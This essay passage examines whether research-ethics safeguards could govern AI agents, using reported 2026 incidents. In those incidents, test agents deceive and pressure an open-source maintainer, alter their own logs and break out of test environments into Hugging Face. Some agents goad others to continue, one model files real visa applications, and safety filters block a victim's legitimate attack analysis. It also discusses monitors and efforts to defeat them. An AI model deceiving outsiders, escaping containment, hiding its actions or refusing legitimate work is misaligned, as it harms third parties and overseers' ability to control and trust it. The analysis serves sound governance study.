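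Repeating a study exactly is less useful than it sounds. Wehr and colleagues reran one study five times from the same question. The agents analysed the data in considerably different ways but reached the same broad conclusions. This is reassuring about the analysis, but all five runs used the same participants, so they could not show whether the result would hold for other people.

An AI system that thinks faster still needs to recruit volunteers. One copy of the system working without pause could finish about 515 studies a year, not counting data collection. If each study needed 288 new participants, the system would have to recruit about 148,000 people a year and pay them about $2.3 million in total. Tomašev and colleagues expect this problem to be worse in medicine, because if AI finds treatments that suit ever smaller groups of patients, each trial will have fewer people to recruit from.

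AI systems can spare some volunteers from trials by using simulations and old medical records to discard bad ideas. But simulations simplify the world, and records can show that two things occur together without showing that one causes the other, so someone eventually has to test the treatment on patients. Equipoise still applies, so a system may not assign patients to a treatment that experts know to be inferior just because the data would be useful. If a dementia drug's benefits or harms take five years to appear, a faster computer will not shorten the trial.

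There is therefore a good case for giving AI scientists considerable freedom with yeast, where a thousand failed experiments may waste little more than materials and electricity. With patients, every experiment puts somebody at risk, so choosing carefully which ideas to test matters more when a system can produce a thousand of them overnight.

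## Could the same checks govern AI systems that act outside research?

Most AI agents that act on the world will run errands rather than experiments. Suppose a company sells an agent that can read and send its customer's email, spend her money and use any website. She asks it to get her boiler repaired. The agent writes to eight plumbers, books three for the same morning, chooses the cheapest and never cancels the other two. One of those two had turned down other work, so he loses a morning's pay because of a system he never agreed to deal with. The Common Rule does not apply, because nobody is trying to produce generalizable knowledge.

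Van de Poel's 16 conditions for trying out a new technology on society are a better test for this agent because they apply whether or not anyone is doing research.

### One agent and the 16 conditions

| Aim | Can be met | Can be met in altered form | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | Learn by other means first; be able to stop; contain risks; scale up gradually | Monitor while protecting privacy; stay flexible; preserve resilience | |
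| Do good | Expect some benefit; make responsibilities clear | | |
| Respect autonomy | | Inform people; get democratic approval; give people influence | Let people withdraw |
| Be just | | Protect vulnerable people; reverse or compensate harm | Share harms and benefits fairly |

The conditions on avoiding harm are mostly within the company's control. It can first try the agent on an imitation internet with invented plumbers and play money. It can make the agent ask before spending more than $50, and release it to 1,000 customers before a million. If the agent runs on the company's own computers, the company can switch off every copy within minutes, which no car maker can do. (It loses this power if it publishes the model for others to run.)

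Monitoring is harder because the agent's records contain the plumbers' emails as well as the customer's. Software could read the records and show people only the suspicious parts, but this would protect privacy imperfectly. The company also can't keep society flexible by itself. If enough firms close their phone lines because agents handle the bookings, people without an agent will struggle to find a plumber.

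It is easy to expect some benefit from the agent but harder to assign responsibility, because the customer gave the instruction, one company trained the model, another built the product and a bank moved the money. Contracts or a statute could settle who must pay the plumber for his lost morning, though a company that writes the contract will probably prefer to make the customer pay.

The plumber's autonomy gets less protection. A label on each message could tell him that he is dealing with software, a legislature could approve a class of agents, and he could complain to the company, but he cannot really withdraw. If half his customers use agents, he would lose half his trade by ignoring labelled messages. Mollen objected to the same coupling in the street-lighting experiment.

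Fairness is also a problem, since the customer gets the benefit while the plumber bears the burden. An agent writing to a stranger cannot tell whether the person is confused or recently bereaved, so it would have to treat everyone as possibly vulnerable. Although a bank can reverse a payment, a distressing email cannot be taken back. One advantage over most experiments on the public is that the agent's records name everyone it contacted, so the company can find and compensate anyone the agent harmed.

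The two failures do not settle whether to allow the agent, because Van de Poel offers the conditions as a framework for argument rather than a checklist. We also already let human secretaries write to strangers without their consent. An agent that sends labelled messages and spends up to $50 seems acceptable. The case is much weaker for one that can open accounts, sign contracts and keep going until it succeeds.

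### Tests that reached outsiders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how well advanced models could carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a 2026 test in which it set seven models a security challenge on simulated networks, across 122 runs. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

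The person most affected was a maintainer of an open-source project, who decides which code changes to accept. An agent invented several people to press the maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to other people, some of them harmful. One member of the public became suspicious and opened the code only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no evidence that the agent's actions caused real-world harm. It worked with GitHub, the site where most of this happened, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had interacted with.

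That is a narrower idea of harm than the one in research ethics. By the Belmont Report's standards, the test wronged the maintainer even though the attack failed, because software deceived someone who had not agreed to take part.

The other case had a larger victim, Hugging Face, which runs a website where researchers share AI models and data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had accessed some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired outside specialists and told law enforcement agencies. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. It found no tampering with the public models, and the security company Elastic reports that the only customer content accessed was answers to cybersecurity tests, in five datasets.

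Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done it during an internal test of their hacking ability. The models had been looking for the test's answers and had also used four accounts on four other services, whose owners OpenAI said it was notifying.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a milder case at Anthropic. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

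### Would a prior review have considered them?

An ordinary ethics committee would probably never have seen these tests, because they were meant to study software rather than maintainers. Even if a committee had seen the plans, it would have had to ask about people the plans didn't mention.

A sensible reviewer could have asked about the risk in AISI's test, because AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the internet. AISI had considered the risk with earlier models and judged it acceptable, but did not revisit this judgment quickly enough as models improved. A single approval at the start would have had the same weakness. A reviewer would have needed to reassess the risk with each new model, which may be far more often than once a year.

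OpenAI's plan would have been more misleading because it was more reassuring. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without direct access to the internet, so a committee that read the plan would probably have concluded that the test could not affect outsiders. Its members could hardly have known about software flaws that OpenAI's own engineers hadn't found.

A scientific reviewer might have noticed a fault in the test's design. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that some tasks may have had no known solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves during the incident. In some of AISI's runs, badly configured instructions similarly led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the test. An impossible task measures little and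 may encourage an agent to look for forbidden ways to complete it. But a test of maximum ability needs very hard tasks, and AISI's agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed.

Going slowly might have helped more than a better plan. If about a fifth of Mythos 5's runs would produce unsanctioned actions, ten supervised trial runs would have a 90% chance of revealing at least one such run (1 − (34/43)¹⁰). The real chance is somewhat different because the runs were not independent, as some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. Drug developers start with a few volunteers for the same reason. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, and a general security alert exposed it on 28 July.

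OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed agents getting forbidden internet access, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how serious this was. OpenAI repaired the damage and resumed the tests. The equivalent in a drug trial would be treating a patient's unexplained collapse and then giving everyone the next dose. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments.

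OpenAI claims that its present monitoring software, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. That comparison somewhat favors the software, because OpenAI improved it using what it had learned from the incident. The company's new procedure for the most severe alerts is more promising. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This stopping rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, although the staff who apply it still work for the company that wants the results.

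### Counterparts of the scientific checks

AI companies already use, or have promised to use, something like each of the checks on research. Most of their versions are less independent than the research checks, and hardly any give an outsider the power to refuse approval.

| Scientific check | Nearest counterpart for AI | Who controls it | Can an outsider stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review of a plan | Written safety case | The company, sometimes with outside reviewers | No |
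| Data monitoring committee | Evaluators inside the company | The company grants access | No |
| Inspection of records | Outside auditor | The company hires the auditor | No |
| Trials in phases | Staged release | The company | Not usually |
| Reports of side effects | Incident reports | Mainly the company | No |

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case written before a training run would resemble the plan a researcher sends to an ethics committee. OpenAI came close to this after the July intrusion, when it kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence that its models were behaving as intended, though it decided for itself how much evidence was enough.

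Anthropic lets outsiders examine some of its arguments. In October and November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published reviews of two sections of the company's August 2026 risk report. They resemble peer review more than ethics review, since they appeared after the report and METR could not withhold permission.

METR has also worked inside companies, where an evaluator can see far more than a journal's reviewer can. In the autumn, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, and found several new weaknesses. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from agents they use internally. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions,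 apart from any exceptions marked in the report.

A company that brings in outside evaluators can still decide what they examine. After the Hugging Face intrusion, two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the warning signs in May, so the evaluators were least able to judge the company's most embarrassing mistake, its handling of those signs.

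On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and outside evaluation. The signatories agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor could start work a month before there are agreed standards to check. Like commercial ethics committees, auditors depend on clients for their income, but a committee can refuse to approve a study, and an auditor under the accord has no such power. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has encouraged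 the industry's "self-policing".

Staged release resembles the phases of a drug trial, except that the company usually decides when to move to the next phase. It also begins too late to prevent some harms. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a more cautious release plan would not have protected Hugging Face.

Incident reporting is changing fastest. In October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's new AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose such incidents. It then appointed an official to design a reporting process, while three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. Outsiders can also report incidents. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in a public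 monitor of AI incidents, is dated 20 July, the day before OpenAI admitted its part, so it could describe the breach but not name the company behind it.

A reporting law can miss the main incidents it is meant to catch because of how it defines its terms. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's announcement. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down its most powerful systems, and would require companies to report serious incidents within 15 days. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents outside "structured testing" and only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face intrusion began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

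In November, the bill was still in committee. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers, though one of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep stronger state rules. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory safety frameworks, but expects divided government to make the outcome uncertain.

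### What a randomised trial of an AI system can establish

A randomised trial can test whether a company's AI agent does people any good, which an auditor cannot establish by checking whether the company follows its own rules. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for trials that randomly give some people access to an AI system and compare them with others.

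Suppose 1,000 small firms volunteer, and researchers give a random half of them an agent that sends invoices and chases late payers. After six months, the firms with the agent have fewer unpaid bills. Because the firms were chosen at random, the researchers can attribute the difference to the agent, within a margin of error, rather than to better-run firms being more likely to adopt AI. Testing the agent on 500 questions about invoicing could not show this, because firms might misuse the agent or spend hours correcting it.

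The trial can still mislead in a way that drug trials mostly avoid, because firms in the control group may use another AI agent without telling the researchers. If 30% of them do, and it works equally well, a true benefit of 10 percentage points will look like 7, and the trial will need about twice as many firms to detect it. The guidelines also recommend a stricter threshold for new claims, a 0.5% chance of a false alarm instead of the usual 5%. At 80% power, this requires about 70% more participants.

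Firms can also affect each other, just as the coached job-seekers may have taken vacancies from other people. If the agent gets its users paid sooner by making the control firms wait longer, the trial will exaggerate its benefit. The trial could also miss harm to people who receive the agent's messages, such as a frail customer who pays a bill she does not owe.

Updating an AI model during a trial can make the result invalid. Suppose the first version gets 1% of invoices wrong, and an update halfway through raises this to 5%. The researchers will report an error rate of about 3%, which is wrong for both versions. The guidelines therefore recommend that researchers use the same version for the whole trial. But if the company replaces the model the week after the trial ends, the researchers have good evidence about a version that is no longer sold.

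A trial provides evidence about one configuration of an AI system, because the instructions and software around the model also affect how it acts. When OpenAI retested its models on the tasks behind the Hugging Face intrusion, it found that they could be over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when run with the instructions and software it gives ordinary ChatGPT users. The guidelines advise against treating a single study as evidence about AI in general.

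A smaller trial after each update is enough to catch common errors but not rare disasters, even if most updates change little, as a company could reasonably argue. If an agent completes 3,000 tasks without a disaster, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. With a million customers who each give it ten tasks a day, that still allows up to 10,000 disasters a day. After a major update, the company has to start counting again. No trial of practical size can rule out rare disasters, so somebody has to keep monitoring the agent after release.

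### Speed, consent and secrecy

Ethics review would be too slow to cover every model update or every action an agent takes. Multi-site reviews have taken months, while companies update models far more often, and a committee couldn't approve each email. It could instead approve a class of actions, such as payments under $50, and review it again only when the company wants to widen it. Most updates would then need no new review, but someone outside the company would have to check that the updates hadn't changed the agent's powers or behaviour.

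Delaying an AI system can also cause deaths. Suppose an agent that checks prescriptions and warns pharmacists would prevent 1,200 deaths a year, but there is a 5% chance that it has a flaw that would kill 5,000 people before anyone stopped it.

1. *Review for a month before release.* The delay costs 100 lives. If review finds the flaw half the time, it saves 0.05 × 5,000 × 0.5 = 125 lives on average, a net gain of 25.
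2. *Release to a tenth of hospitals for the first month.* The delay elsewhere costs 90 lives. If the flaw shows itself in that month, it kills 500 people instead of 5,000, which saves 0.05 × 4,500 = 225 lives on average, a net gain of 135.
3. *Do both.* Once release is gradual, the review saves only 0.05 × 500 × 0.5 = 12.5 more lives and costs about another 100.

On these invented figures, gradual release is much better than prior review. Prior review is better if the flaw takes years to appear or the harm spreads beyond the first hospitals, because then nobody can stop the harm in time. Prior review is therefore most useful for actions whose effects are slow to appear, irreversible or hard to contain.

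Too much caution can also hurt the people it should protect. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters could not tell a victim from an attacker and blocked the requests, so the company used an openly available model instead. Van de Poel's condition about resilience applies here, since a society that relies on a few heavily restricted models may find it harder to respond to an attack.

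Consent is difficult for a different reason: nobody can ask permission from everyone an agent might contact, and asking would itself mean contacting them. But people accept ordinary letters and phone calls from strangers without having consented to them. They can fairly object to deception, intrusion and danger. A company could therefore forbid its agent to do anything to a stranger that a person could not lawfully and honestly do without asking. Under this rule, the boiler agent could still write to plumbers, but no agent could invent people to pressure a software maintainer. This standard of conduct would protect people, but unlike consent, it would not give them a choice.

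Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. Companies don't want competitors to see their methods, and a full account of an attack could help others repeat it. After the intrusion, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model mainly responsible and restricted researchers' access to it. That was prudent, but it also prevents outside teams from repeating the tests. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Confidential access would allow this without making anything dangerous public. Readers would have to trust the investigators, as they trust drug inspectors who read a manufacturer's private records, so the company should not choose who investigates.

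Finally, agents meet situations that no protocol foresaw. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people, because it was not clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction. During the Hugging Face intrusion, some of OpenAI's agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the hacking was "clearly unethical". Another hesitated until another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Agents' own ethical restraint is therefore useful but unreliable. Doctors also meet emergencies that their protocol doesn't cover, and the usual answer is to limit what they may do and require them to stop and ask. AISI now wants tests to limit in advance what an agent can reach, instead of relying on it to behave well.

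### Licences, crash investigators and lawsuits

Critics may accept all these replies and still think research ethics is the wrong model, because a company that sells an AI agent is more like a drug maker or an airline than a psychologist.

Under product licensing, a regulator would have to approve an agent before anyone could sell it. Unlike the accord's audits, licensing is binding and independent. It works best for a product with a fixed design and a stated purpose, and a general-purpose agent has neither. A regulator could instead license specific powers, with one licence for sending messages and another for moving money. A licence to sell would not cover tests inside a company, so it would not have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion. Drug regulation does cover testing, since in the United States a company normally needs the FDA's clearance before it first tests a new drug on people.

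Aviation offers another model, in which an independent board investigates American airliner crashes and recommends changes but leaves punishment to others. On 18 November, two members of Congress proposed a similar board for major cyber and AI incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the board would identify root causes but could not enforce rules or assign liability. People may speak more openly to an investigator who cannot punish them. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, so the board would have enough to investigate.

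Such a board needs access to evidence whether or not a company consents. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony. The board would also need records that the agents themselves cannot alter. In the AISI case, when someone publicly challenged the agent's code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

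Liability doesn't require a committee or cause delays. If companies have to pay for the damage their agents do, they have a reason to prevent it, and they know more about their agents than any regulator does. Hugging Face would make a good plaintiff because it is an identifiable company and can add up what the intrusion cost. But the plumber who lost a morning probably wouldn't sue, and the software maintainer lost little that a court could measure. The liable company might also be unable to pay for a very large disaster.

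Criminal law fits even less well. Rep. Ted Lieu's office points out in *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) that the same break-ins would be a felony if a human had committed them. But serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

These approaches are compatible and serve different purposes. A licence limits what a company may sell, an investigation helps prevent the next accident, and liability compensates some of the victims. None of them necessarily makes anyone ask, before a test begins, what the test could do to people who are neither customers nor participants. An ethics committee could ask that question, but only if its remit included such people and it could repeat its review each time the AI model changed.
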